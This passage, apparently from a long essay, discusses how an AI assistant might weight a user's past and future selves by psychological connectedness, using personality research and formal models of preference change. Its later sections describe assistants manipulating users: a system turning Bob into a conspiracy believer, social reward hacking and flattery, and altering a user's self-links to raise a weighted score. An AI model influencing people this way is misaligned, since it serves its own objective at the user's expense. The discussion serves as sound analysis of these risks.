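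Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2023) found in eight studies, with 9,570 US participants, that people who felt more overlap with their future selves also paid more attention to the future consequences of their actions. Low felt continuity therefore does not make people more concerned about the future in general. This is compatible with the Save the Children result, because every dollar donated came out of the future self's share. Bartels and colleagues point out that the donation pattern could be different when the future self's interests do not compete with other people's.

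A graded target would reproduce only part of this behaviour. The people in these experiments let some of the money go to strangers, whereas lowering the weight on Maria at 70 only gives more influence to the other stages of her life, because the sum includes nobody else.

### Changes that people expect or want

Felt continuity also differs systematically from connectedness. In their review, *Identity, Personal Continuity, and Psychological Connectedness across Time and over Transformation*, Urminsky and Bartels note that a change can reduce connectedness without making people feel any less like themselves. They describe experiments by Sarah Molouki and Bartels that separated whether a change was for the better from whether people expected or wanted it. Improvements generally disrupted felt continuity less than declines did, but whether the change fitted the person's expectations and desires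 mattered most.

A young woman who hopes university will change her might feel just as close to her future self if she goes as if she stays at home, even though she would keep fewer of her present beliefs and habits by going. Weights based on felt continuity would not penalise her for going, which avoids one of Steuwer's objections to discounting by connectedness. But Parfit's argument is about the psychological links that actually hold, so a designer who prefers felt continuity because it penalises hoped-for changes less needs a different argument.

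Hope also distorts people's predictions about their future selves. Urminsky and Bartels report that people generally expect to improve and often neglect the possibility that they will change for the worse. Maria may picture herself at 70 as a calmer version of who she is now and rate her connectedness to that self highly, without considering that she might become bitter or lose her memory.

### Predicted and actual change

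In 2013, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported that people of all ages underestimate how much they will change, which they called the end of history illusion. More than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68 took part in their studies of personality, values and preferences. Some participants said how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. The 30-year-olds, for example, remembered more change than the 20-year-olds predicted, and the same pattern held at every age.

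Quoidbach and his colleagues found the same pattern when they asked about money. People said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago.

The main comparison has an obvious weakness because it compares one group's predictions with another group's memories. If 30-year-olds exaggerate how much they have changed, the gap would appear even if the 20-year-olds predicted correctly. The researchers addressed this for personality by using a US survey that tested the same adults about ten years apart. The measured change was closer to what people remembered than to what they predicted, which suggests that at least part of the error is in the predictions.

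Their measure of predicted personality change has a different problem. Participants filled in a questionnaire as themselves now and again as they thought they would in ten years. Suppose Maria scores 5 out of 7 for sociability and thinks she is equally likely to be at 3 or 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, so the questionnaires would show no predicted change, even though she is sure she will move two points. People who expect to change but do not know in which direction will look as if they expect to stay the same. A rating of overall similarity avoids this because people rate how much they will change, whatever the direction.

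Longitudinal studies, which test the same people repeatedly, are a better measure of actual change. In 2000, Brent Roberts and Wendy DelVecchio combined the results of 152 of them to see whether people who scored higher than others on a trait still did about seven years later. The correlation between earlier and later scores was 0.54 in the college years, 0.64 at 30 and about 0.74 between 50 and 70. So if Maria predicts that she will change little, she is more likely to be right at 50 than at 30.

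People change much more over longer periods. In 2019, Rodica Damian and colleagues published a study of 1,795 Americans who had answered a personality questionnaire at secondary school and again fifty years later. The average correlation between the two sets of trait scores was 0.31 after the researchers corrected for measurement error. Depending on the trait, 20% to 60% of people had changed by more than measurement error could explain. The average trait score had moved by half a standard deviation, mostly toward greater maturity.

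Damian and her colleagues also compared each person's whole pattern of traits at the two ages. The average correlation was 0.37, but it fell to 0.17 once they removed what the person had in common with everyone else. Parfit suggested that distinctive links deserve more weight, but the distinctive part of these people's personalities lasted least.

None of these figures can serve as a connectedness weight. A correlation between people's earlier and later scores shows whether they have kept their places relative to one another. If everyone became equally more conscientious, the correlation would be perfect even though everyone had changed. Personality is also only one kind of link. A person whose traits have shifted may still have the same marriage, the same religion and a clear memory of being 17.

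### Weights taken from a person's own forecast

If people do underestimate how much they will change, weights based on their own forecasts will be too high, which can reverse a decision. In Fernando's decision about the charity scheme, signing up scored +8 at 40 and −10 at 70. Suppose he predicts that he will hardly change, and the assistant gives his score at 70 a weight of 0.85. Signing up then scores 8 − 8.5 = −0.5, and the assistant declines. If his actual connectedness will be 0.6, signing up should have scored 8 − 6 = +2.

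The error protects Fernando at 70 by bringing his weight closer to the 1 he would get under equal weighting. If it were corrected, the assistant would follow the graded target more accurately but pay less attention to what he will want in old age. Someone who thinks a trustee's equal weights are right has no reason to want the correction.

People may also rate their connectedness to equally distant past and future selves differently because they remember one and forecast the other. Maria at 50 can remember how much she has changed since she was 30, but may not expect to change as much again by 70. If she rates her connectedness to her 30-year-old self at 40 out of 100 and to her 70-year-old self at 70 out of 100, the assistant would give her future self almost twice the weight of her past self. Part of that difference could be real, since personality is more stable after 50, but the rest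 would come from comparing a remembered change with an imagined one.

Lowering everyone's forecasts by some average amount would not work well, because people differ too much in how much they change. In the fifty-year study, at least 40% of people showed no reliable change on any given trait. If Fernando is one of the people who stay much the same, his forecast of 0.85 may be right, and the correction would reduce the weight given to his 70-year-old self because other people had changed.

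## Estimating connectedness from data

Maria's assistant could estimate how much has lasted between two ages by comparing records of her at each, instead of relying on how close she feels to her past or future self. When she is 50, it could use twenty years of records to try to calculate the weight for Maria at 30, which earlier examples simply set at 0.4.

Bartels and Urminsky (2010), in *Impatience as Intertemporal Egoism*, define connectedness as the proportion of a person's defining psychological features that the person believes will persist. Counting the features that do persist would measure actual connectedness. A count also fits Parfit's account. Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, explains that for Parfit each link either holds or does not, so stronger connectedness means more links rather than more vivid ones.

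### A candidate index

The assistant first needs a list of psychological features. *The Diachronic Self, chapter 3* adds abilities, values and projects to the kinds Parfit names, and points out that the kinds overlap. For example, someone's belief in God may consist partly of a tendency to feel guilty. An assistant that listed both separately would count one change twice.

The assistant also has to decide how finely to divide the features. Maria's attachment to the valley could be one value or a dozen beliefs about its farms and streams. To stop the longest list from dominating, an index can work out the share that has lasted within each kind of feature and then average the kinds:

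C = Σₖ vₖ · (retainedₖ / sampledₖ)

Here *k* runs over the kinds of feature, and the weights vₖ add up to 1. For each kind, the number sampled is how many features the assistant found in its records of Maria at 30, and the number retained is how many of those link her to Maria at 50.

Next, the assistant needs evidence about each feature at both ages. For memories, it can choose events that Maria described at 30 and ask her about them at 50 without giving away the details. It can ask her the same yes-or-no questions about her beliefs and values at both ages, and give her the same questionnaire about her traits. For intentions, it can look up plans she made at 30 and check whether she carried them out or still means to.

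Estimating connectedness also requires a rule for what counts as the same feature. Maria might rate living near her family 5 out of 7 now, after rating it 7 at age 30. A strict rule would treat that value as lost, and a lenient one would treat it as kept. Half credit is a natural compromise, but it departs from Parfit's idea that each link either holds or does not. The designers should choose the rule before seeing the results so they can't adjust it to get the weight they want.

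Suppose the assistant finds the following:

| Kind of feature | Sampled at 30 | Retained at 50 | Share retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memories | 20 | 14 | 0.70 |
| Beliefs | 20 | 12 | 0.60 |
| Traits | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Values | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |
| Intentions | 10 | 3 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, Maria's connectedness to herself at 30 is 0.50. A designer who thinks memory matters most might give 60% of the weight to memory and 10% to each of the other kinds, which raises the figure to 0.60. Giving the 60% to values instead lowers it to 0.40.

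The estimate also has sampling error, because the assistant sampled only 70 features. If it chose them at random and they change independently, a 95% interval around 0.50 runs from about 0.38 to 0.62. The real uncertainty is greater because features often change together. If Maria lost her faith at 40, several of her beliefs, values and intentions probably changed too.

The index also measures what share of Maria at 30 has survived, which can differ from the share of Maria at 50 that dates from that time. If she has twice as many values, plans and memories at 50 as she had at 30, and half of the earlier ones survive, they make up only a quarter of the total at 50. Parfit avoids this ambiguity by comparing the number of links with the number that hold over an ordinary day, but no assistant could count those links.

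### Which features people treat as central

Psychologists have studied which features people consider most important to who someone is. In *The essential moral self*, Strohminger and Nichols (2014) told 148 Americans about Jim, an accountant who receives a partial brain transplant after a car accident. Participants rated their agreement that the patient was still Jim, from 1 (completely agree) to 7 (completely disagree). The average rating was 2.3 if he thought and acted as before, 2.7 if he could no longer recognise objects, 3.7 if he had lost either his memories or all his desires, and 4.8 if he had lost his moral conscience.

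In another study, they asked 209 people how much a pill would change someone if it removed a single trait. They also asked 79 people to imagine meeting a friend after forty years and to rate how much various changes would alter the friend's true self. Molouki and Bartels (2017), in *Personal change and the continuity of the self*, asked participants similar questions about their own futures. All three studies used scales from 0 to 100, on which higher numbers mean greater disruption.

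| Feature that changes | Pill (Strohminger and Nichols) | Friend after forty years (Strohminger and Nichols) | Oneself (Molouki and Bartels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 61 | 62 | 63 |
| Personality | 52 | 45 | 48 |
| Desires and preferences | 40 | 31 | 37 |
| Memories | 39 | 36 | 26 |

Strohminger and Nichols wondered whether memories might matter more to the person who loses them than to anyone else. The last column doesn't support that idea, although changing some memories is much less drastic than Jim's amnesia.

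An assistant could use the figures for the friend as weights. There are none for beliefs or intentions, but it could use the memory figure for beliefs, because the memory category included factual knowledge, and the desires figure for intentions. Maria's connectedness would then be 0.48, almost the same as with equal weights, because the largest weight is only twice the smallest.

Scores differ more within a kind, such as memory, than between kinds. In the pill study, removing traumatic memories scored 66 and removing memories of commuting scored 22. By these standards, Maria loses much less by forgetting twenty train journeys than by forgetting her childhood home. The index should therefore weight individual memories, or at least sample the ones that matter to her.

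The friend study also conflicts with Parfit's suggestion that distinctive links deserve extra weight. Participants thought a change affected the true self less when they thought the change was rarer. They treated kindness as more central than taste in music, even though nearly everyone is kind to some degree.

These ratings depend on who gives them. *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that people who score higher on a measure of psychopathic traits give morality less extra weight, or none. An assistant could use Maria's own ratings, but it would then have to decide whether to ask her at 30 or at 50. *The Moral Self and Moral Duties* describes an objection by Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom, who think this research confuses being the same person with being similar. Their objection matters less for an index of connectedness, which is not meant to settle identity. But if participants were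 judging similarity, their ratings may not show which links give a person reason to care about another stage of their life.

In *Beliefs About the Causal Structure of the Self-Concept* (2016), Chen, Urminsky and Bartels propose a more individual way to set the weights. They suggest that the more causal connections a person thinks a feature has to their other features, the more it defines them. In their first experiment, 239 people marked the causal links among 16 features, such as honesty, shyness, childhood memories and height. They also rated how much a change in each feature would disrupt their own identity, that of someone close to them or that of a person in general.

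Among those who answered about themselves, features with more causal links had higher average disruption ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Within each person's answers, the average correlation was 0.34. It fell to 0.15 when the researchers left out height, hunger and two other features they had expected to matter little. In a second experiment, 189 people listed 16 important features of their own or of someone close to them, and the average correlation for those describing themselves was 0.24. The researchers also varied the story about a fictional man so that his lonely childhood memories either caused his shyness or resulted from it, and again found support for their proposal.

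Causal links therefore explain some of what people consider central, but not enough to determine the weights. Collecting them would also be laborious, because Maria's 70 features allow 4,830 links from one to another. Using them could also exaggerate a single change. If her sense of duty to her family supported five plans and she lost it, she would lose a heavily weighted value and then the five plans as well.

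### How approval can enter the weights

In Molouki and Bartels' first study, 292 people rated how much they would still be themselves if 40 of their characteristics changed. Improvements scored an average of 27 for disruption, and declines scored 50. The gap was widest for morality and personality, the features that people consider most central.

In the second study, people who imagined a characteristic getting worse rated the disruption at 72 if they had expected it to stay the same, but at 39 if they had expected the decline. In another study, people chose something about themselves that they wanted to improve. They rated the disruption at 15 when they imagined that it improved and at 33 when they imagined that it stayed the same. An assistant that used these ratings to measure connectedness would treat the unchanged trait as a weaker link than the improved one.

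It would also favour changes that somebody approves of. Suppose a plan scores +6 by Maria's present standards and −10 by the standards she will have in twenty years. If the assistant regards this change in standards as an improvement, it might subtract the disruption score of 27 from 100 and give her later self a weight of 0.73. The plan scores 6 − 7.3 = −1.3, and the assistant rejects it. If the assistant regards the same change as a decline, the weight is 0.50, the plan scores +1, and the assistant accepts it.

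Maria's later self would therefore have enough weight to stop the plan only if the assistant approved of the person she was going to become. People disagree about which changes are good. If she left her family's church, some of her relatives might consider it moral decline, while her friends considered it moral growth. Strohminger and Nichols cite earlier research showing that people's own moral beliefs affect whether they attribute a moral change to someone's true self. If the designers take their weights from a survey, the weights may partly reflect the participants' moral beliefs, even though they look like measurements of connectedness.

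Asking about a change without specifying its direction does not fully solve this. When Molouki and Bartels asked people to imagine that a characteristic would change, without saying whether for better or worse, the average rating was 44, close to the 50 for declines. They suggest that people may already expect to improve, and so take any mention of change to mean something unexpected and bad. The causal maps are safer here because Maria can say what her honesty affects without saying whether more of it would be good.

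Some designers may want better values to count for more, as Burri thought reasonable in Fernanda's case. They could add a separate term for the quality of a stage's values and tell Maria about it. She could then object to their moral judgement, which would be hard to do if it were hidden in an estimate of connectedness.

### Resemblance without a link

Suppose Maria was careful with money at 30 because she was poor, spent freely at 40, and became careful again at 50 because she wanted to open a bakery. A questionnaire would give the same result at 30 and 50, so the index would count the trait as retained. But Parfit's links are causal, and her thrift at 50 has a new cause, so it may not be linked to her thrift at 30.

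In *The Diachronic Self*, Sarah gives up her plan to read Aristotle, and later Brian, who has never heard of her, reads the complete works. His act matches her intention but is not connected to it. Such coincidences can also happen within one life. Maria might drop a plan to learn Portuguese, then start learning the language fifteen years later because she has hired a Brazilian baker.

Similarity can also miss real links. At 30, Maria may have intended to learn bookkeeping. By 50 she has learned it and no longer intends to, so a comparison of her goals would show that one had disappeared, even though carrying out the intention created a link between her earlier and later selves.

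Records from the years in between help with both errors. They can show that Maria stopped being thrifty at 40, or that her bookkeeping course followed from her plan. They are less useful for showing whether she remembers a wedding from the experience itself or from a video that her assistant played last year. (The assistant's influence on what it measures is a larger problem.)

Estimating Maria's traits from her writing makes the assistant more likely to find changes that didn't happen. At 30 she wrote mostly to friends, and at 50 she writes mostly to suppliers, so she may seem colder in her later messages without having changed. If the assistant used different language models to assess her at each age, the models might also score the same message differently. It can avoid this problem by keeping the old messages and assessing both sets with one model. To correct for the change in audience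 and topic, it needs messages from both ages to similar people about similar things.

### Retest noise

Maria's answer at 50 may also differ because she was unsure both times. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, studied how often people's moral judgements change within days. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how long they had waited and how many years of life they stood to gain.

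Of the 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five planned sessions, which were about two days apart. Each session had 60 choices. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, with the details in a new order each time so that people would not recognise them. On average, participants departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice involved more trade-offs.

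Instability of this size can look like a large loss of connectedness. Suppose someone has a settled answer to every yes-or-no question but accidentally gives the other one 6% of the time. Two of their answers to the same question will differ about 11% of the time, because either could be the slip. If they slip 20% of the time, their answers will differ 32% of the time. The table shows the share of answers that would match at two ages, depending on how many settled answers had stayed the same.

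| Settled answers that stayed the same | Matching answers with 6% slips | Matching answers with 20% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89% | 68% |
| 80% | 73% | 61% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 35% | 43% |

A hesitant person whose views have not changed would match on 68% of answers, while a decisive person who has changed a fifth of their views would match on 73%. An assistant that ignored slips would therefore give the hesitant person's past self less weight, even though that person's views are the same. When most of a person's views have changed, slips instead raise the match rate and hide some of the change.

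The assistant can correct for this by asking the same questions twice within a short period. If *d* is the share of answers that differ on the retest and *A* is the share that match across twenty years, the share of settled answers that stayed the same is:

q = (A − d) / (1 − 2d)

Maria gave matching answers on 60% of her beliefs and 30% of her values. If 18% of her answers differ when the assistant asks again a week later, the corrected figures are 66% and 19%. The equally weighted index falls only from 0.50 to 0.49, because the two corrections nearly cancel out. The formula assumes that she makes answering errors independently and equally often at both ages. If she remembers what she said last week, the retest will make her look more consistent than she is.

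A week is also long enough for some real change. Slips should be about as common after an hour as after a month, whereas real changes accumulate. An assistant could therefore compare answers given at many intervals, treating disagreement at the shortest intervals as noise and any additional disagreement at longer ones as change. Keswani and colleagues' figure of 6% to 20% cannot serve as the noise level, because it combines repeats within a session with repeats on different days.

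They did find some sign of change over time. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and the models agreed slightly less when the sessions were further apart, with a correlation of −0.12. Some of the disagreement must come from fitting each model to only 60 choices, but that alone would not make the disagreement grow with the time between sessions.

Even when a change is real, it may be wrong for an assistant to follow it. The 147 participants who were most stable on both measures came to rely more on whichever factor they already thought most important. They might have been working out what they believed, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Another 153 were less stable on both measures and kept changing how much weight they gave different factors. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone do not show why a person changed, and recommend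 asking people for their reasons.

Methods for training AI systems on changing preferences have the same problem. Keswani and colleagues mention one that gives more weight to a person's latest choices and another that tolerates noisy answers. Favouring recent choices makes sense if Maria has changed her mind, but if she is just tired, the assistant would mistake the effects of her fatigue for a change in her preferences.

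### What an assistant can check

An assistant can test how well it knows Maria by predicting answers she has not yet given. Keswani and colleagues made such predictions with small neural networks trained on each participant's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. When the researchers trained the networks on one session and predicted later ones, errors for the least stable group also rose over time in three of four tests. A similar rise for Maria would suggest that the assistant's model of her was becoming outdated.

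Good predictions would not show that the feature weights were correct. Two designers could use the same model of Maria and predict her answers equally well, even if one gives 60% of the weight to memories and the other gives 60% to values. Her later behavior can't show which of them is right about how much each link matters. They could choose the weights that best match her own ratings of closeness, but they would then be estimating how connected she feels rather than how connected she is.

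Tests of an assistant's long-term memory also can't establish how connected a person is to her earlier self. An assistant that can retrieve everything Maria told it at 30 has good evidence about her at that age, but not about what she still remembers. It must also keep dated versions of her preferences, because if it replaces "wants land in the valley" with "wants a bakery", it will know what she wants now but be unable to measure how much she has changed.

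It can check whether the disputed weights affect the decision. If Maria at 70 has a weight of 0.4, the bakery wins for any weight on Maria at 30 below 0.8. The index is an average of shares between 0.30 and 0.70, so it also falls in that range. If those shares are right, the bakery wins however the designers weight memories against values.

The weight on Maria at 70 is harder to estimate because she has no records from that age yet. The assistant could assume that she will change as much in the next twenty years as in the last twenty, then adjust for the greater stability of personality after 50 and the risk of dementia. It can test this method by seeing how well her records from 30 to 40 would have predicted her at 50, and by trying it on other people. The forecast for Maria will still be unconfirmed until she is 70, after she has spent the money.

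Whether the fund goes to the pension or the bakery depends on that forecast. With a weight of 0.50 on Maria at 30, the pension is the better choice once the weight on Maria at 70 passes about 0.44. The assistant would therefore choose the pension at a forecast of 0.50 and the bakery at 0.40, although these forecasts differ by less than the sampling error in its estimate of her past.

The assistant also has to forecast Maria's wishes at 70 together with the weight they should get. Suppose two futures are equally likely. In one, Maria changes little, so her wishes at 70 get a weight of 0.8, and she prefers the pension to the bakery by 6 points. In the other, she changes a great deal, so her wishes get a weight of 0.2, and she prefers the pension by 10 points. Pettigrew's method requires multiplying weight by preference within each future and then averaging, which gives the pension an advantage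 of 3.4. Multiplying the average weight of 0.5 by the average preference of 8 gives 4 instead. Maria at 30 and Maria at 50 together favour the bakery by 3.5, so the assistant would open the bakery under Pettigrew's method but buy the pension if it multiplied the averages.

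## When the assistant changes the person it serves

A forecast of Maria at 70 has to account for the assistant's influence on her. If they talk every day for twenty years, the assistant will affect what she remembers, believes and wants. It could then raise its score by changing her instead of giving her what she already wanted. Carroll and colleagues, who described the conflict over Alice's fast food, built a mathematical model of this problem.

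### Bob, Diana and Derek

The model extends the Markov decision process (MDP), the usual way to describe a series of decisions in machine learning. An MDP consists of the possible states of the world, the actions a system can take, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and a reward function that scores every step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total score.

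A Dynamic Reward MDP extends a standard MDP with the person's cognitive state, meaning anything that affects how they evaluate outcomes, such as their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change this state as well as the outside world. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, which can score any step, even one that happens while the person is in a different state. People can therefore have views today about how a system should treat them after they have changed.

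In one example, a system can at each step show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a believer, or do nothing, which returns him to his ordinary views. By his ordinary standards, showing him the theories scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. By his standards as a believer, the scores are 100 and −100. The table shows total scores over three steps, starting from his ordinary views.

| What the system does | Ordinary Bob judges every step | Bob the believer judges every step | Bob judges each step as he is at the time |
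|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | −300 | 30 |
| Shows him the theories | −300 | 300 | 100 |

Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous when no policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach. Bob's case is ambiguous because his two sets of standards favour opposite policies.

The system in the last column tries to satisfy Bob as he is at each moment. It makes him a believer because he objects once and then approves twice. Over two steps it would leave him alone, since showing him the theories would score 0 in total and doing nothing would score 20. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the changed person would give higher average scores in the long run, changing them is the best policy over a long enough period. This is a concern for an assistant that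 serves someone for decades.

In the model, a policy influences a person if it makes the probabilities of the cognitive states they go through different from what they would have been if the system had done nothing. An objective has an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but can create others. For example, a recommender that plans only one step ahead may choose clickbait, which users like at first, because it doesn't account for their later disillusionment.

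In another example with the same scores and probabilities as Bob's, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her sofa. She doesn't want to be nudged while she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her even at those times. Many people would approve of the trainer but object to the conspiracy theories in Bob's case. No formula that uses only these scores and probabilities can match both judgments. Adding connectedness to the formula might not help, since Bob might keep as many of his memories, plans and traits as Diana keeps of hers.

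The third example, adapted from Parfit, is about Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet even though it would not make him happy. He does nothing about it, but an assistant could motivate him. As a poet, he would dislike the life and score each step of it at −10. An assistant that judges everything by his original standards will push him into poetry and keep him there. It causes his preferences to change even though it ignores such changes, because they change when he gets what he first wanted.

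### Eight objectives and their failures

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in whose evaluation counts.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each step judges that step | Makes Bob a believer |
| Final reward | The person at the end judges every step | Permits any influence that wins approval by the end |
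| Initial reward | The person at the start judges every step | Locks in early preferences, or makes Derek an unhappy poet |
| Myopic reward | The person now judges only the next step | Chooses clickbait, and cannot plan ahead |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | Still makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided the system does not alter how they change | Often allows only inaction |
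| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Requires a moral choice, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state the person could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Some of these objectives resemble current practice. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of finished answers, which is close to final reward, so a model can earn a high rating by flattering or persuading the rater. The resemblance is approximate because developers rarely specify how their methods should treat people whose preferences change.

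Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either encourage undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their small invented examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often. Better measurement would not prevent these failures, because they occur even when the system knows all of the person's reward functions. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of how to treat changing selves.

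### Connectedness weights as a ninth objective

The eight do not include connectedness weights, but a graded target can be tested the same way. Like several of the eight, it adds up evaluations from different times. But it also gives the assistant a second way to gain by changing the person, because the assistant can affect both how well a later stage fares and how much that stage counts.

The following numbers are illustrative and do not come from Carroll and colleagues. Suppose Maria's present stage has a welfare of 5 and a weight of 1. The assistant can keep her much as she is, by suggesting familiar people and activities, or help her grow. If she stays much the same, her later stage will have a welfare of 6 and a weight of 0.9. If she grows, it will have a welfare of 10 but a weight of 0.4.

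| What the assistant does | Later welfare | Later weight | Raw total | Normalised total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her the same | 6 | 0.9 | 10.4 | 5.47 |
| Lets her grow | 10 | 0.4 | 9.0 | 6.43 |
| Keeps her the same, with a hard future | 2 | 0.9 | 6.8 | 3.58 |
| Loosens the connection, with a hard future | 2 | 0.4 | 5.8 | 4.14 |

As in the young woman's choice about university, raw weights favour staying the same and normalised weights favour growth. But normalised weights fail in the last two rows, where her later welfare will be 2 whatever the assistant does. The assistant then scores higher if it makes her less connected to her later self, whose life will be hard. This raises its score as much as increasing her later welfare from 2 to about 3.2 would with the weight kept at 0.9, but it doesn't benefit her.

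This happens because the normalised total is a weighted average, so the assistant can raise it by weakening Maria's links to stages that are worse off than her present one and strengthening her links to better ones. With raw weights, the assistant can raise the total by strengthening her links to any stage with welfare above zero and weakening her links to any stage below zero. In both cases, the assistant has a reason to alter the links apart from any benefit to her.

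If the sum measures what each stage wants, the assistant can also weaken opposition. Fernando at 70 opposes the charity scheme, so the assistant could raise the scheme's total by helping him lose touch with his old friends, habits and plans.

### Evidence that assistants change people

Several recent studies suggest that assistants affect their users enough for these incentives to matter, though none has followed people for years.

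The most direct evidence is about moral judgements. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly, on a nine-point scale. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral discussion. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

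Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average rating of the acts in the leniency condition fell from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 after it and 6.8 at the follow-up. For the 26 people who also had acts in the strictness condition, the average rating of those acts rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other acts did not change significantly.

The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate something again. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. Participants found the two chatbots equally convincing, which the researchers take as a sign that people did not notice the persuasion, although nobody seems to have asked them directly. The chatbot had little consistent effect on how severely participants wanted to punish the acts. The study therefore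 gives good evidence of lasting changes in particular judgements, but weaker evidence that people's underlying values changed. Unlike this chatbot, an ordinary assistant has no instruction to change anyone's morals.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) studied conversations closer to normal use. For five days, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day. One group's chatbot remembered earlier sessions, another's had personal information from a survey, and a third's had none. In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot as the days passed and became more willing to take its advice. By the end, they also found it more acceptable for people to seek care and friendship from chatbots. In the group with memory and the group without personal information, people became less comfortable asking other people for advice.

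Personalisation made no significant difference to how close people felt or to their confidence in their abilities. The study had no group without a chatbot, so some of the changes could have come from thinking about relationships for five days.

*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) is a survey experiment in which people changed their beliefs after reading AI answers written in advance. It did not test whether the changes lasted. In its fact-checking task the AI was always right, so people who moved towards its answers were becoming better informed, and a measure of influence should not treat that as harm.

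Changes in how people see themselves affect connectedness more directly. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* cites research suggesting that people who use a chatbot for a long time can come to see themselves as more like it in personality, without noticing the change. If this happened to Maria, it could also distort the index of connectedness. She might seem to have kept the same traits from 50 to 60 because she resembled her assistant at both ages.

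*Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* argues that in a lasting relationship with an AI, people's preferences and the perceptions on which they base their feedback form partly within the relationship. Socioaffective alignment means aligning a system with human goals while accounting for how the person and the system influence each other.

The paper warns of social reward hacking, in which a system uses social cues to get longer conversations or better ratings while harming the person's long-term well-being. This can happen unintentionally, since training on approval can produce flattery. The paper predicts that personalisation will strengthen the sense of a relationship by making an assistant harder to replace. The five-day trial found no such effect on closeness, but it may have been too short to test a claim about sustained relationships.

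### Weights as if the assistant had done nothing

A designer could remove the reward for altering Maria's links by fixing each weight at the value it would have had without the assistant. Suppose her later stage would have had a weight of 0.6. With raw weights, the assistant scores 8.6 for keeping her the same and 11 for letting her grow. If her later welfare will be 2 either way, it scores 6.2 for both actions, so it gains nothing by loosening her links. Fixing the weights also stops the assistant from penalising a change that Maria asked it to help with.

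The repair works for the weights but leaves the assistant free to change what Maria wants. If the sum uses each stage's standards, the assistant can still raise it by making her easier to satisfy. Designers could also use the standards she would have had without the assistant, but that is close to the natural shifts reward. Under that reward, the assistant would still push Derek into poetry, because he would have kept his ambition if nobody had encouraged him.

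The assistant also needs information about who Maria would have been without it. After twenty years, no record can show this, and if some of her preferences formed in conversation with the assistant, they may have no natural version to recover. "Doing nothing" is hard to define too. An assistant that has always paid Maria's bills will affect her a great deal if it suddenly stops.

### Influence that every stage accepts

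Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, ParetoUD, lets a system influence a person only if its policy scores at least as well as inaction under the reward function of every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one that it cannot improve under any of these reward functions without making it worse under another. For example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. All of Taylor's possible selves think that staying stuck is worst, so an assistant may encourage either career.

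This rule only compares each policy with inaction by the standards of each stage, so it needs neither connectedness weights nor a common scale for comparing stages. This removes the incentive to change how much a stage counts. The drawback is that any single stage can veto a policy. Suppose that leaving Maria's fund in the bank scores 4 by her standards at 30, 50 and 70. Using the original table of scores, the land fails at 50 and the bakery fails at 30 and 70, so only the pension passes. If the bank instead scores 5 at 30, the pension fails too, and the money stays in the bank.

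The veto extends to cognitive states that may never occur. The version of Bob who believes conspiracy theories can block a policy even if nobody ever shows him one. The rule protects Bob from the theories, but it also forbids the trainer from nudging Diana, because she objects when tired.

### Pettigrew's test for nudges

A nudge presents a choice in a way that makes people more likely to pick one option without removing the others, as when a cafeteria lists healthy meals first. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person would welcome it afterwards, when fully informed and thinking clearly. Sunstein and the philosopher L. A. Paul later objected that a nudge may change the values the person uses to judge it.

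In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) asks whether a person's approval both before and after a nudge is enough to justify it. In his example, someone values parenthood at 128 and a child-free life at 120, but if they have a child, those values will fall to 12 and 8. A nudge towards parenthood would fit their preference at both times, but it would lead them into a life they hardly value.

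His own test also requires approval at both times, but it scores each option by a weighted average of the values of the person's different selves. If the present self gets a weight of 3/4 and the future self 1/4, parenthood scores 99 before the choice. The child-free life, which would leave the person's values unchanged, scores 120, so the nudge toward parenthood is illegitimate.

Another person values a child-free life at 12 and parenthood at 8, but would value parenthood at 128 after adopting a child. With the same weights, parenthood scores 38 against 12, and Pettigrew accepts a nudge towards adoption. The result hardly depends on the weights, since parenthood scores higher whenever the future self's weight is more than 1/30. A nudge can therefore be acceptable largely because of the enthusiasm it will create.

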